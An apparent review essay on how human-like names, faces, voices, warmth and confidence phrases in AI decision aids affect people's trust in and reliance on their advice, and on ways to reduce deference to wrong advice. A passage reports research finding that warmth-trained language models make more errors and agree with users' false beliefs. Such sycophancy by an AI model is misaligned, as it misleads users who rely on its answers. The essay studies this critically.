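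Responsibility is also spread more widely than in a cockpit. The vendor can say that it only recommends, the recruiter that she followed the company's procedure, and the company that it bought a tested product. Bigman's finding that people hold a company less responsible when an algorithm discriminates suggests that public anger will not fully make up for this spread of responsibility. But the law does not depend on anger, and in the United States a disparity produced by a hiring procedure can be enough to begin an investigation of the employer, whatever its motive.

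Supervisors have more reason than recruiters to check an automated rating before they accept it. They usually have to explain a poor rating to the employee in person and may have to keep working with that employee for years, whereas recruiters don't have to speak to the people they reject. An experiment could test this by asking some participants to explain each decision to the person it affects.

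## Human-like names, faces and voices on decision aids

Suppose a hiring aid comes in two versions. One displays a score and a short summary of each application. The other is called Clara, has a photograph of a woman's face, and reads the same summary aloud. Both use the same model, so a recruiter has no more reason to accept Clara's scores than the plain version's. If the recruiter accepts more of Clara's scores, the human-like presentation is the cause.

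### Why a human-like surface might matter

People apply social rules to machines, often without noticing. In 2000 Nass and Moon described an experiment in which people rated a computer more favourably when they entered the rating on that computer than when they used a different computer or a paper form, as if they were being polite to it. A recruiter might hesitate to overrule Clara for the same reason.

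People also infer a mind from human-like cues. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed that people anthropomorphise for three reasons: they want social contact, they want to understand and predict what is around them, and some features remind them of humans. Of these, a designer controls only the features. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* describes the response to such features as automatic and gives eyes and a voice as examples.

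Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) link human-like presentation to deference in *The Mind in the Machine*. They reason that people prefer a thoughtful doctor to a thoughtless one, so a machine that seems able to think and sense its surroundings should also seem better at its job.

Psychologists distinguish between an adviser's perceived warmth, which signals good intentions, and perceived competence, which signals ability. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, similarly distinguish affective trust, which comes from warmth and emotional bonds, from cognitive trust, which rests on ability and reliability. A human-like style can raise one and lower the other. The paper cites research in which informal language made an adviser seem friendlier but less professional.

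In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, people watched videos of a robot advising a player in a shell game, in which the player guesses where an object is hidden. They gave the warmer robot higher trust ratings, and making it more human-like did not change how much the warmth helped. But the more and less human-like versions used the same robot, and the researchers thought the difference between them may have been too weak to show an effect.

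A machine-like presentation could increase deference instead, because it suggests consistency. The Osaka students gave more weight to ChatGPT's advice than to advice from their peers, and people are slower to see bias in a computed decision than in a human one. A recruiter who accepts a score because it seems impersonal might question it more if it came from Clara.

Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, expect superficial human-like features to matter only briefly. They model trust as a person's confidence that she can predict when the aid will fail. A face may raise her expectations at first, but it doesn't help her predict errors, so its effect should fade as she sees more of them.

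### Trust, following and forgiving

A human-like name, face or voice could affect what people say about their trust in an aid, how often they follow it at first, and how often they keep following it after an error. Studies often merge these three outcomes. For example, a recruiter might follow the human-like version, Clara, and the plain version equally often in the first week, but be more likely to keep following Clara after its first mistake.

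Carter and colleagues describe an investment game with six levels of facial realism, in which people preferred the more realistic faces but did not entrust more money to them. They also describe a study in which novices reported more trust in robots that moved their heads as people do, but the difference disappeared once the novices understood what the robots could do.

More deference is not always harmful either. The claims reviewer is right on 80 of 100 claims, and her aid is right on 90. They disagree on 26 claims, and the aid is right on 18 of those. If a friendly face made her accept the aid's answer on an additional 10% of the disagreements, she would correct about 1.8 more errors and adopt 0.8 new ones. With an aid that is right only half the time, the same change would correct 1 error and add 4. A study of whether a face causes over-reliance therefore has to include wrong advice and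 record how people respond to it.

### A car called Iris

Waytz and colleagues put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, a second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and a third had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice. Each person drove two courses of about six minutes and filled in a questionnaire after the first. During the second, another vehicle pulled out and hit them, a crash that almost nobody could avoid.

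The researchers reasoned that people who trusted the car would stay calmer in the accident. They measured how much each driver's heart rate rose and asked 42 students to rate from video how startled each driver looked. The table compares Iris with the unnamed self-driving car. The effect size, d, is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

| Measure | Effect of the name, gender and voice |
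|---|---|
| How much of a mind the car seemed to have | Higher, d = 0.65 |
| Stated trust | No significant difference (p = 0.14) |
| Calm during the accident | Higher, d = 0.68 |
| Stated trust and calm combined | Higher, d = 0.48 |
| Blame for the accident | Lower, d = 0.44 |

The best-known result, that people trust a human-like car more, therefore depends on the combined score. People said they trusted Iris a little more than the unnamed car, but that difference could be due to chance. Carter and colleagues still say in their summary of the experiment that these features raised self-reported trust.

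Calmness is a doubtful measure of trust, because people in the unnamed self-driving car reported far more trust than those who drove themselves but were no calmer in the accident. The two parts of the measure, heart rate and startle, were also only weakly correlated (0.28). A pleasant voice may relax people without changing what they believe about the car. The group with the unnamed car also heard the experimenter read the script aloud, while the group with the talking car heard a recording of it.

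Nobody in the simulator received wrong advice or had to decide whether to accept advice. The researchers' closest measure of complacency was how long people looked away from the simulated road, which was under 3% of the time in both self-driving cars. People blamed Iris and its makers less than the unnamed car and its makers, but the other driver had clearly caused the accident, so this doesn't show whom people would blame if Iris were at fault.

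### A financial adviser called Alex

*Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments by Hermann and Alberhasky, published as *The Trusted Partner for financial decision making*. Participants, all in relationships, imagined inheriting $10,000 and chose between a riskier fund and a safer one. They then received advice to switch and rated how likely they were to follow it.

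People were more willing to follow advice from a romantic partner than from an unnamed AI adviser. In the second experiment, with 298 people, the researchers added an AI adviser named "Alex". People were about as willing to follow Alex's advice as their partner's, and less willing to follow the unnamed adviser's. Feeling that the adviser cared about them explained more of these differences than believing it was skilled.

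The evidence for an effect of the name comes from this one experiment. Each group had about 100 people, so finding no difference between Alex and a partner does not establish that people treat them the same. Participants stated what they intended to do in an imaginary situation where neither fund was the wrong choice, so the experiment measured acceptance, not over-reliance. Hermann warns that human-like design could lead to over-reliance on flawed systems, but he and Alberhasky did not test this.

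In two of the other experiments, participants accepted advice the partner had used AI to form as readily as the partner's own advice. The same may happen at work when a manager passes on an aid's recommendation in person, although a colleague does not have a partner's emotional influence.

Reani and colleagues asked 1,256 people to use a financial decision-support system with one of several human-like designs, then measured how risky they thought it would be to follow its advice. People who found the system more human-like reported more of both kinds of trust the study measured, and people with more trust saw less risk. Among people who knew little about finance, those who found the system more human-like saw less risk because they thought it more competent, but among people who knew more about finance, those who found it more human-like saw more risk.

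These results are partly correlational. The researchers could randomly assign only the design each person saw, but they analysed how human-like each person found the system, because two people can react differently to the same design. Someone who is trusting by nature may see the system as both more human-like and less risky, without either impression causing the other. Perceived risk is also an attitude, and a person can think advice is risky and still take it.

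Human-like design does not always reassure people. Reani and colleagues describe research by Kim and McGill in which human-like features on gambling machines increased perceived risk for people who felt they had little power and reduced it for people who felt powerful.

### Advice that gets worse

*Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) examined how people respond when an adviser makes errors. It tested two opposing views, that people apply the same social norms to computers as to other people, and that they respond to machines differently. In three experiments, participants received advice from a computer, an avatar (a human-like figure on a screen) or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable.

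De Visser and colleagues found that trust in the more human-like agents broke down less easily, especially when participants were more uncertain. When the agents also used human-like behavior to repair trust, the differences between them largely disappeared.

The researchers call this "trust resilience". It is an advantage if a reliable aid makes an occasional mistake and people would otherwise abandon it, as they abandoned the forecasting model that outperformed them. But in these experiments the advice was getting worse, so people who kept their trust came to trust the source more than they should have.

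*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* describes an attempt to replicate the result. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with advice from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. For each word, they made a guess, saw the recommendation, rated their trust and gave a final answer. The share of correct recommendations fell from 100% to 67.5%, 50% and finally 0%. Trust fell at different rates for different agents, but the researchers found little evidence of resilience in any of them.

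Few people can guess a foreign word with much confidence, so the task should have made resilience more likely if uncertainty strengthens it. However, each person was advised by all four agents and may have come to see them as one unreliable system. The 96 words were also spread over four agents and four levels of reliability, which left only about six words for each combination.

A voice may have more effect than a face. *Talking body*, a paper on human-like bodies and voices, cites a study in which a "smiling voice" increased trust in an agent and sustained it despite evidence that the agent was untrustworthy.

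### Human-like faces on wrong answers

Carter and colleagues tested appearance and voice with an aid that was right 50% of the time. Ninety-eight students looked at 96 ships through a simulated submarine periscope and identified each ship's class (warship or merchant) and heading. The aid, which was called SAM and had a man's voice, advised them. It was right about every ship in clear weather, half of them in haze and none in fog. A student who rejected its advice had to enter both answers by hand.

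Half of the students saw SAM as a humanoid robot face, and the others saw it as a camera lens. The researchers had asked 50 online workers to compare ten robot faces and used the one they most often chose as competent and trustworthy. Students rated the robot face as more human-like than the lens. But the researchers found no evidence that the face changed how much students trusted SAM, how confident they were when they accepted its advice, or how well they chose which advice to accept. Every student heard the same name and a male voice, so the experiment did not test the effects of those features.

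The voice also had three versions. One was a monotone, one rose and fell at random, and one fell when SAM was right and rose, as in a question, when SAM was wrong. Students rated both varied voices as more human-like than the monotone, but only the voice whose tone signalled whether SAM was right improved their use of the advice.

This supports the prediction that human-like features help when they make errors predictable. It is weaker evidence of what a real aid could achieve, because SAM's voice identified every error exactly. If the voice rose on "warship", the ship was a merchant. A real aid that could detect its errors this reliably could correct them.

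In the two experiments of the thesis *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people watched a video of a crime and then read a witness statement that contained false details, supposedly from a robot that looked human, mechanical or something in between. The researcher expected people to believe the eerie, almost human robots less, but the robot's appearance did not affect how far the false details misled them. This measure is closer to over-reliance than a trust rating is, although misremembering a crime is not the same as accepting a recommendation.

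In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), researchers gave people advice from panels of three AI advisers, some with human-like faces and names and a conversational tone. They found that these cues made no significant difference to reliance or accuracy on any task. They suggest that people see AI as especially good with numbers and that human-like cues may have weakened this authority. If so, the cues could have made the advisers more likeable but less authoritative, with the two effects cancelling out.

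A few studies have found that a human-like face changes behaviour. Carter and colleagues describe a medical phone app that younger users, but not older ones, trusted and relied on more when it included a photograph of a young woman doctor. The photograph suggested medical expertise as well as a human presence, and the Osaka students' response to linguists shows that an expert's title alone can attract reliance.

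### The average effect

Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found that human-like design increases trust on average. *Talking body* summarises a meta-analysis of 78 studies of robots, with about 6,000 participants, which found a medium-sized effect on perceived trust. It also cites *Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (2021), a meta-analysis of 108 samples and about 11,000 participants that covered robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service. That analysis found that the effect of human-like design on customers' intention to use a robot depended on the type of service and the robot's gender. Perceived trust and intention to use a robot are both attitudes.

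The third, by Yee and colleagues, covered 25 studies of human-like faces from 1996 to 2005. According to Carter and colleagues, having a face explained about 2% of the variation in both stated trust and behavioural measures such as task performance. More realistic faces made no further difference to behaviour. Yee and colleagues suspected that even these small effects might arise because participants guessed what the experimenters wanted.

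Recent work on appearance is consistent with a small effect. *The AI of the Beholder* (2025), a virtual-reality study, found no effect of healthcare robots' appearance on trust. *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a Lund University thesis based on videos, found that people may base their trust more on an agent's performance than on its human-like looks or behaviour. Participants also attributed much the same kind of mind to every agent, which conflicts with Iris's higher ratings.

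Even a small effect could matter when the advice is wrong. An effect that explains 2% of the variation is roughly equivalent to a d of 0.29. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, 43% of students who used an aid accepted its wrong diagnosis, and an effect of that size would raise the share to about 56%. Researchers would need about 230 people in each group to detect such a change reliably if each person saw one wrong diagnosis. Carter and colleagues had about 49 students for each version of SAM's appearance, though each student saw 48 wrong answers.

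## Human-like language and roles in conversational AI

A chatbot can seem human without a face or a voice. Suppose the hiring aid Clara works only in text. A plain version might report that an applicant scores 41 out of 100 because he has no sales experience. A human-like version might write, "I've been through his application and I'm worried. I'm sure he isn't ready, so shall we look at the next one?" Both messages are based on the same score, but the second uses the first person, claims a feeling, expresses certainty and treats the recruiter as a partner.

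Language models, the systems that generate a chatbot's replies, can produce either version, and a developer can switch between them with a few lines of instructions. The word "sure" gives the recruiter information about how reliable the advice is, although that information may be wrong. "Worried" may make the advice harder to refuse without telling her anything about its reliability.

### What people notice in a conversation

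*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes a chatbot seem human. The researchers asked 1,100 people in ten countries to chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes, in their own languages, about everyday topics such as food. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim to be human. Almost 68% still rated it as somewhat or completely human-like, and 75% rated it as conscious.

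People gave different answers when they explained in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and 22.5% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Asking people in a questionnaire whether a chatbot is conscious may therefore elicit a belief they would not have volunteered. The percentages are rough, because two researchers who sorted the same answers often disagreed about which categories applied.

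People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave the chatbot an average human-likeness rating of 3.98 out of 5. The average in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea was 3.29.

### A more human-like chatbot in six countries

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues then ran an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 each from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. They turned two bundles of features on or off, which gave four versions of the same chatbot:

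- **Design:** a name (Alex, or a local equivalent), a human emoji, informal wording, and replies that varied in length and speed.
- **Sociability:** warmth, empathy, social follow-up questions, and a personality that adapted to the user's style.

The chatbot version with both the design and sociability bundles scored 0.39 points higher on the five-point human-likeness scale than the version with neither. Design alone added 0.20 and sociability alone 0.18. Neither bundle made the chatbot seem significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious.

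The researchers asked participants how much they trusted the AI system, whether they trusted its information to be correct, and whether they would trust it more than other people. Participants also played a trust game for real money. Each received 100 points and could send any number of them to the AI system. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the system decided how many to return. For example, a participant who sent 40 points would finish with 120 if the system returned half of the resulting 120, and with 60 if it returned nothing. Participants knew that the system was trying to maximise its own points.

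People sent almost the same amount to the most and least human-like versions (d = 0.002), and the sample of about 600 people per version was large enough to rule out a difference of d = 0.20 or more. Scores on the trust questions did not rise significantly either. But people sent more messages to the most human-like version (d = 0.25), so they talked to the chatbot for longer, and may have enjoyed it more, without trusting it more.

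This is the strongest evidence against the idea that human-like language generally raises trust, but it is weaker evidence about reliance on advice. The trust game measures whether people expect the system to treat them well, and someone who expects it to keep her points might still accept its answer to a factual question. Nobody in the experiment received wrong advice. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also caution that people seeking medical or financial advice may respond differently from people chatting about food.

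Some effects differed from the average in individual countries. In Brazil, people who talked to human-like versions reported more trust, wrote more, and were more inclined to use the system again and see it as a friend. In Japan, the design bundle on its own lowered reported trust, willingness to use the system again, and the sense that it could be a friend.

These country results are uncertain. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to detect an effect of about d = 0.40 but not a small one. The researchers compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. About five of those would look statistically significant by chance even if the design had no effect. The researchers call this analysis exploratory.

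The Japanese result may also have little to do with human-likeness. According to the paper's abstract, the design made the chatbot seem more human in every country, but the increase for the version with both bundles was significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. Japanese participants may have disliked the emojis or the uneven reply times.

### Liked more and followed less

The Georgia Tech news release *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni, who studied human-like and robotic agents for her doctorate in psychology. In the first, participants answered trivia questions, saw an AI system's answers and could then change their own. Those who rated the system as more human-like changed their answers less often.

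The second experiment used a voice agent and moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you. Participants liked the human-like agent better but followed the robotic one more. In the third, participants played a game in which each side could cooperate or not. They became less cooperative over time with the human-like agent but not with the robotic one. In a driving simulation, participants did not consistently obey either agent.

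Scott-Sharoni attributes the pattern to automation bias, which the release defines as a tendency to see machines as more objective than people. That tendency is only one possible cause of what most researchers call automation bias, but it would explain why people defer more to a system with a robotic manner. The recruiter may treat a bare score as a measurement and Clara's worry as an opinion.

The release does not give the number of participants or report whether the agents' advice was right. It concludes that robotic agents are better where safety depends on compliance, but this is true only if the advice is right, because wrong advice from a robotic agent would do more harm if more people followed it. The trivia result is a correlation, so people who found the agent human-like may have differed from the others in other ways.

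### Attributing intelligence and attributing feelings

People can call a chatbot human-like because it seems clever or because it seems to have feelings. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested whether this distinction matters for advice. They asked 410 US adults to rate how capable ChatGPT was of ten mental states related to intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. On a scale from 1 to 100, the average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

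The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw ChatGPT's supposed choice and could change their own. The researchers took this advice from people who had done the task earlier, which let them control its accuracy.

People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT followed its advice much more often, while those who attributed more experience to it followed its advice slightly less often. Participants' ratings of how likely ChatGPT was to be conscious had a weak negative correlation with taking its advice (−0.10), but a positive correlation with how much they said they trusted it in general (0.25). A researcher who used only the trust question would have concluded that believing a chatbot is conscious makes people defer to it, which the advice-taking results did not support.

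Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see a system with emotions as volatile or biased, and therefore a poor source of facts. They add that the pattern could reverse for advice about relationships or mental health, where a capacity for feeling might seem more relevant than memory. They did not manipulate participants' beliefs, so some other trait could explain both those beliefs and participants' choices.

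The experiment shows that participants deferred to the advice, but not that deferring made them less accurate. They were right 62.7% of the time before seeing the advice, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time. When they and the advice disagreed on a question with two possible answers, the advice was right about half the time. Participants switched to the advice in 58% of these cases, which left their accuracy almost unchanged at 63.1%. They had been told the advice came from ChatGPT, so they could reasonably have expected it to be more accurate than their own answers.

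### Warmth and sympathy

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied a chatbot's manner more precisely. They gave 115 people, mostly young adults, a chatbot instructed to show two traits at a minimal, medium or maximal level. The traits were warmth and competence for about half of the participants, and affective empathy (sharing someone's feelings) and cognitive empathy (understanding those feelings) for the rest. The table shows how far ratings on a seven-point scale rose when a trait went from minimal to maximal.

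| Trait | Human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No significant change | +2.31 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No significant change |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |

Warmth made the chatbot seem much more human but raised trust only a little, while competence raised trust a lot and made the chatbot seem only a little more human. Sharing the user's feelings had no detectable effect on trust. These results fit the finding that people take advice from a system they consider intelligent, whatever they think of its feelings. Each participant talked to all nine combinations of levels in a single session, so the differences were easier to notice than they would be for someone who uses only one chatbot. The study also measured only what people said.

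Two student theses come closer to testing whether people follow warm advice. Su, in *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, asked 227 US adults to read a conversation between a chatbot and a woman called Anna, who had received a security alert or was wondering whether to wear a mask. The chatbot gave her either a numbered list of steps or similar steps with sympathy and questions about her worries. Participants then rated how likely they would be to follow the advice in her place.

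The supportive version of the chatbot made people feel more cared for, but their willingness to follow its advice depended mainly on whether they thought it was competent. Feeling cared for predicted willingness only in low-stakes scenarios. The supportive replies were also much longer, so tone was not the only difference.

In *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026), 108 people judged four moral dilemmas, received advice from a chatbot and could then revise their answers. One chatbot expressed care, another used "we" and treated the dilemma as a shared problem, and a third was neutral. The weight of advice, which measures how far people shift their answers towards the advice, did not differ significantly between the three. But participants did not perceive the styles as meaningfully different, so the wording may have been too subtle to test whether style affects reliance on advice.

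In an exploratory analysis, people unsure of their first answer moved further towards the warm chatbot's advice than the neutral one's. In the avatar experiments by de Visser and colleagues, human-like features also mattered more when people were uncertain. If other researchers confirm this, a recruiter with no clear view of an applicant would be more open to Clara's sympathetic tone than one who has made up her mind.

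### Warmer models make more mistakes

A warm manner can also change the advice itself. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbots' replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, keeping the content the same. They trained five language models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and compared each warm model with its original.

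| Type of question | Increase in wrong answers after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.2 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The average increase was 7.4 points in the researchers' statistical model. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which may describe the worst combinations of model and question. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, because the warm models were more likely to agree with it, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

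Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, with one exception among the smaller models, so the training had not made them worse in general. Two models trained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style had error rates ranging from 3 percentage points higher than the originals to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also raised errors, but by less and not as consistently. The study was published under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, which suits such varied results.

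The study shows that the same level of deference would lead to more errors after warmth training. It had no human participants, so it does not show that people defer to warm models. In the insurance example, calling the garage saves £40 on average when the aid is wrong on 10% of claims. If warmth training raised the aid's error rate by 7.4 percentage points, the call would save about £70, but the reviewer could not tell from the warmer replies that she had more reason to check.

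Sycophancy also reduces the disagreements that can alert the reviewer to errors. When she forms her view independently, she disagrees with 8 of the aid's 10 errors, and each disagreement gives her a reason to look again. If she tells a sycophantic aid her view before asking for its opinion, it will disagree with her less often and correct fewer of her mistakes. Its agreement may also make her more confident in those mistakes.

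Developers have reasons to make their models warm. In the ten-country study, 76% of participants wanted a more human-like AI system than the one they had just used. Ibrahim and colleagues report that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants its models to keep a "warm relationship" with users. According to Georgia Tech, OpenAI scaled back a sycophantic version of ChatGPT in 2025. When Ibrahim and colleagues only instructed models to be warm, the results were uneven, which suggests that warm models do not always agree too readily.

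### "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure"

Chatbot answers often include phrases that express a level of confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when different phrases of this kind introduced it.

| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
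| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "With high certainty it's" | 92% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

These differences are far larger than those researchers have found for names, faces or warmth. Even small changes in wording seem to matter, since the rate was 92% for "I'm quite sure" but 52% for "I'm pretty sure". However, every percentage in the results is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so a gap of a few points is not meaningful.

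The phrases also give indirect evidence about first-person speech. People relied equally often on "With high certainty it's" and "I'm completely sure it's", and equally often on the impersonal and first-person expressions of doubt. In these examples, reliance depended on how much confidence the phrase expressed. A direct test would need many more judgements of phrases that differ only in the word "I".

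*Relying on the Unreliable* is mainly about language models' reluctance to express uncertainty. If a model rarely admits doubt, its users will tend to rely on its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Admitting doubt helps only if the doubtful answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose the claims aid is right on 90 of 100 claims and introduces each label with either "I am certain" or "I'm not sure". If the reviewer relied on them 96% and 4% of the time, these would be the results:

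| When the aid expresses doubt | Wrong labels she relies on | Right labels she does not rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| On 20 claims at random, 2 of them wrong | 7.8 | 20.2 |
| On 20 claims, 8 of them wrong | 2.2 | 14.6 |

If she doubts the aid at random, she avoids about two wrong labels but sets aside about 17 more right ones. If her doubt tracks the aid's errors, she avoids about seven wrong labels and sets aside 11 more right ones, though she may recover those by checking them. Similarly, the voice of SAM, the submarine aid in Carter and colleagues' experiment, improved students' choices because its tone rose only when the aid was wrong.

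### Systems that "know" and "decide"

The way a company describes a system can also make it seem human before anyone uses it. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, with 954 people and eight pairs of fictional products, such as two legal advice systems or two personal assistants. They wrote two short descriptions of each product, a human-like one that used words for thinking, acting, communicating or biology (such as "know", "decide" or "neurons") and a mechanical one that avoided such words.

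Each participant read about a pair of products, one described in human-like language and the other in mechanical language, and chose the one they would be more likely to trust. They chose the product with the human-like description 51% of the time, which is not significantly different from the 50% expected if the language had no effect. The result was nearly the same for a question about which product would give its users better output.

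The average again hides differences between products. People preferred the human-like descriptions of recommender systems and personal assistants, but in one of the two rounds they preferred the mechanical descriptions of drones. In the other round, the researchers gave every product a different type of human-like language, and people still preferred the human-like descriptions of personal assistants. The kind of product therefore seems to matter more than the wording. With so many comparisons, some of these differences may be due to chance.

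Participants had to choose a product even if they distrusted both. Some said they picked the one that would do less damage if it failed. A recruiter rarely has such a choice because her employer selects the hiring aid. The aid's description might still affect how closely she checks its scores, but the experiment did not measure this.

### A tool, a companion or a colleague

The role given to a system affects what people expect from it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that a companion role changes which mental capacities people think a model has. If the companion role mainly leads people to attribute feelings to the model, the findings on ChatGPT's advice give no reason to expect more deference on factual questions. A role that suggests expertise, such as "senior analyst", might have more influence.

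Some companies go further and present an AI system as an employee, with a name and a job title. This could plausibly make managers check its work either less or more.

If people share responsibility with a computer as they do with a colleague, calling it an "employee" should strengthen this tendency. A manager may feel that the system answers for its own mistakes, as a human analyst would. But it can't lose its job or explain itself to a rejected applicant, so no one takes on the responsibility she gives up. Politeness might also make her reluctant to redo its work.

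Presenting a system as an employee might, however, lead people to check it more, since managers usually review a new employee's work but few people check a calculator. A job title might also make computed scores seem less impartial, so people might question a score from "Clara, our new analyst" more than the same score from "the screening system".

An experiment could separate these effects by giving managers the same recommendations, some of them wrong, and describing the source as a tool, an AI employee or a human employee. The researchers would need to record which applications each manager opened and whom the manager held responsible for the errors. Because a job title suggests both a person and a level of skill, some groups should see a junior title and others a senior one.

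Talay's *Is Your Co-Worker Human Enough to Trust* describes a doctoral project at Leeds University Business School on human-like AI in hiring. Participants act as human resources professionals and assess candidates with an AI assistant, which appears as either a human-like avatar or a basic chatbot and is either more or less accurate. Talay plans to measure stated trust, how often people follow the recommendations, how quickly they decide, and signs of stress in their skin and heartbeat. The description includes no results.

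Talay varies the assistant's accuracy as well as its appearance, so the experiment could show whether the avatar leads people to accept more wrong recommendations or only more right ones. Talay calls such systems "digital colleagues" but does not vary the assistant's job title, so the experiment would not show the title's effect.

Talay also cites a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, in which 66% of users relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, though only 42% of respondents were willing to trust AI in human resources. A recruiter who distrusts Clara may therefore still follow her scores.

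### The evidence by behaviour

Expressed confidence is the only behaviour here with a large measured effect on reliance. For most of the others, studies have measured people's impressions rather than their reliance, or have tested several features together without separating their effects.

| Behaviour | What people say about the system | Whether they follow its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing certainty | Not the focus of the study | Much more often |
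| Expressing doubt | Not the focus of the study | Much less often |
| Warmth | More human, slightly more trustworthy | No overall difference in a small test that may have been too subtle; possibly more often if they are unsure |
| Claims of feeling | More human, no more trustworthy | Untested directly, but people who attribute feelings to ChatGPT follow it slightly less often |
| A name, emojis and informal wording together | More human, with no overall change in trust | Not measured; no overall change in points entrusted |
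| Small talk | Tested only along with warmth and other social behaviour | Not measured separately |
| First-person speech | Not measured separately | About as often as with impersonal wording, in a few examples |
| A generally human-like manner | More likeable | Less often in the Georgia Tech experiments on trivia and moral questions |
| Human-like product descriptions | No overall preference | Not measured |
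| The role of colleague or employee | Not measured separately | Unknown from these studies, with arguments in both directions |

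## What reduces deference to wrong advice

Checking an aid's output is worthwhile when p × c × L > k, where p is the chance that the aid is wrong, c is the chance that a check catches the error, L is the loss from a wrong answer, and k is the effort of checking. Most attempts to reduce over-reliance change one of these quantities or the reviewer's estimate of it. Training tries to correct her estimate of p, and accountability makes her bear more of L. A confidence display gives her a separate p for each case, and a clear explanation lowers k. Other designs make her think about a case even if she would not have chosen to.

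A measure that only makes people distrust the aid will lead them to follow wrong advice less often, but also to reject correct advice more often.

### Teaching people about the errors

In a follow-up study, Skitka tested three kinds of instruction on 144 students in 96 crews, half of them single students and half pairs. The aid gave six wrong directives and failed to announce six events. Skitka told one group that they could verify the directives against the gauges and the map, and another that they must. The third group also had to verify the directives, but first learned that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

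| Instruction | Average commission errors (out of 6) |
|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 |
| You must verify | 3.31 |
| You must verify, plus teaching about the two errors | 2.59 |

Crews that learned about the errors had about a third fewer commission errors than crews given the usual instruction, but they still followed 43% of the wrong directives. The order to verify made no significant difference on its own.

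Skitka also reports that the teaching worked significantly better than the order alone, but her figures make this doubtful. If each group had 32 crews, the gap between 3.31 and 2.59 is only about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance, while the gap between 3.84 and 2.59 is nearly three. The study therefore supports using teaching and the order together, but doesn't show that the teaching itself contributed.

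Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each directive, but it had no effect. The prompt appeared with both right and wrong directives, so it didn't help crews tell which ones needed checking.

None of this reduced omission errors. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and 51% missed at least one, although the last group had learned to watch the instruments without waiting for the aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same difference between commission and omission errors in the journal version. A likely reason is that people can apply the lesson when they see a wrong directive, but nothing prompts them to apply it when the aid is silent. Students would have had to keep checking the gauges throughout the flight to catch an unannounced event, and the joystick task took most of their attention.

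In a study of 48 pilots, no training or instruction helped, which is why reviews often state that training does not prevent automation bias. But 48 people are too few to establish that. Even with only two groups of 24 pilots, the study would have had more than a one in four chance of missing an effect as large as Skitka's. Pilots may also have less to learn from a short lesson than students who have never used such an aid.

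The content of the training may matter more than the amount. The physicians in Qazi's 2025 trial had 20 hours of instruction about AI, and wrong advice still misled them. But AutoCAMS trainees who had seen the aid fail checked it more thoroughly than trainees who had only been told it could fail. In hiring, there is only weak evidence that taking an implicit association test beforehand makes reviewers more careful with a biased aid.

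### Adding a second person

In Skitka's study, students who flew in pairs made no fewer errors of either kind than students who flew alone, although many experiments show that people work harder when others are present.

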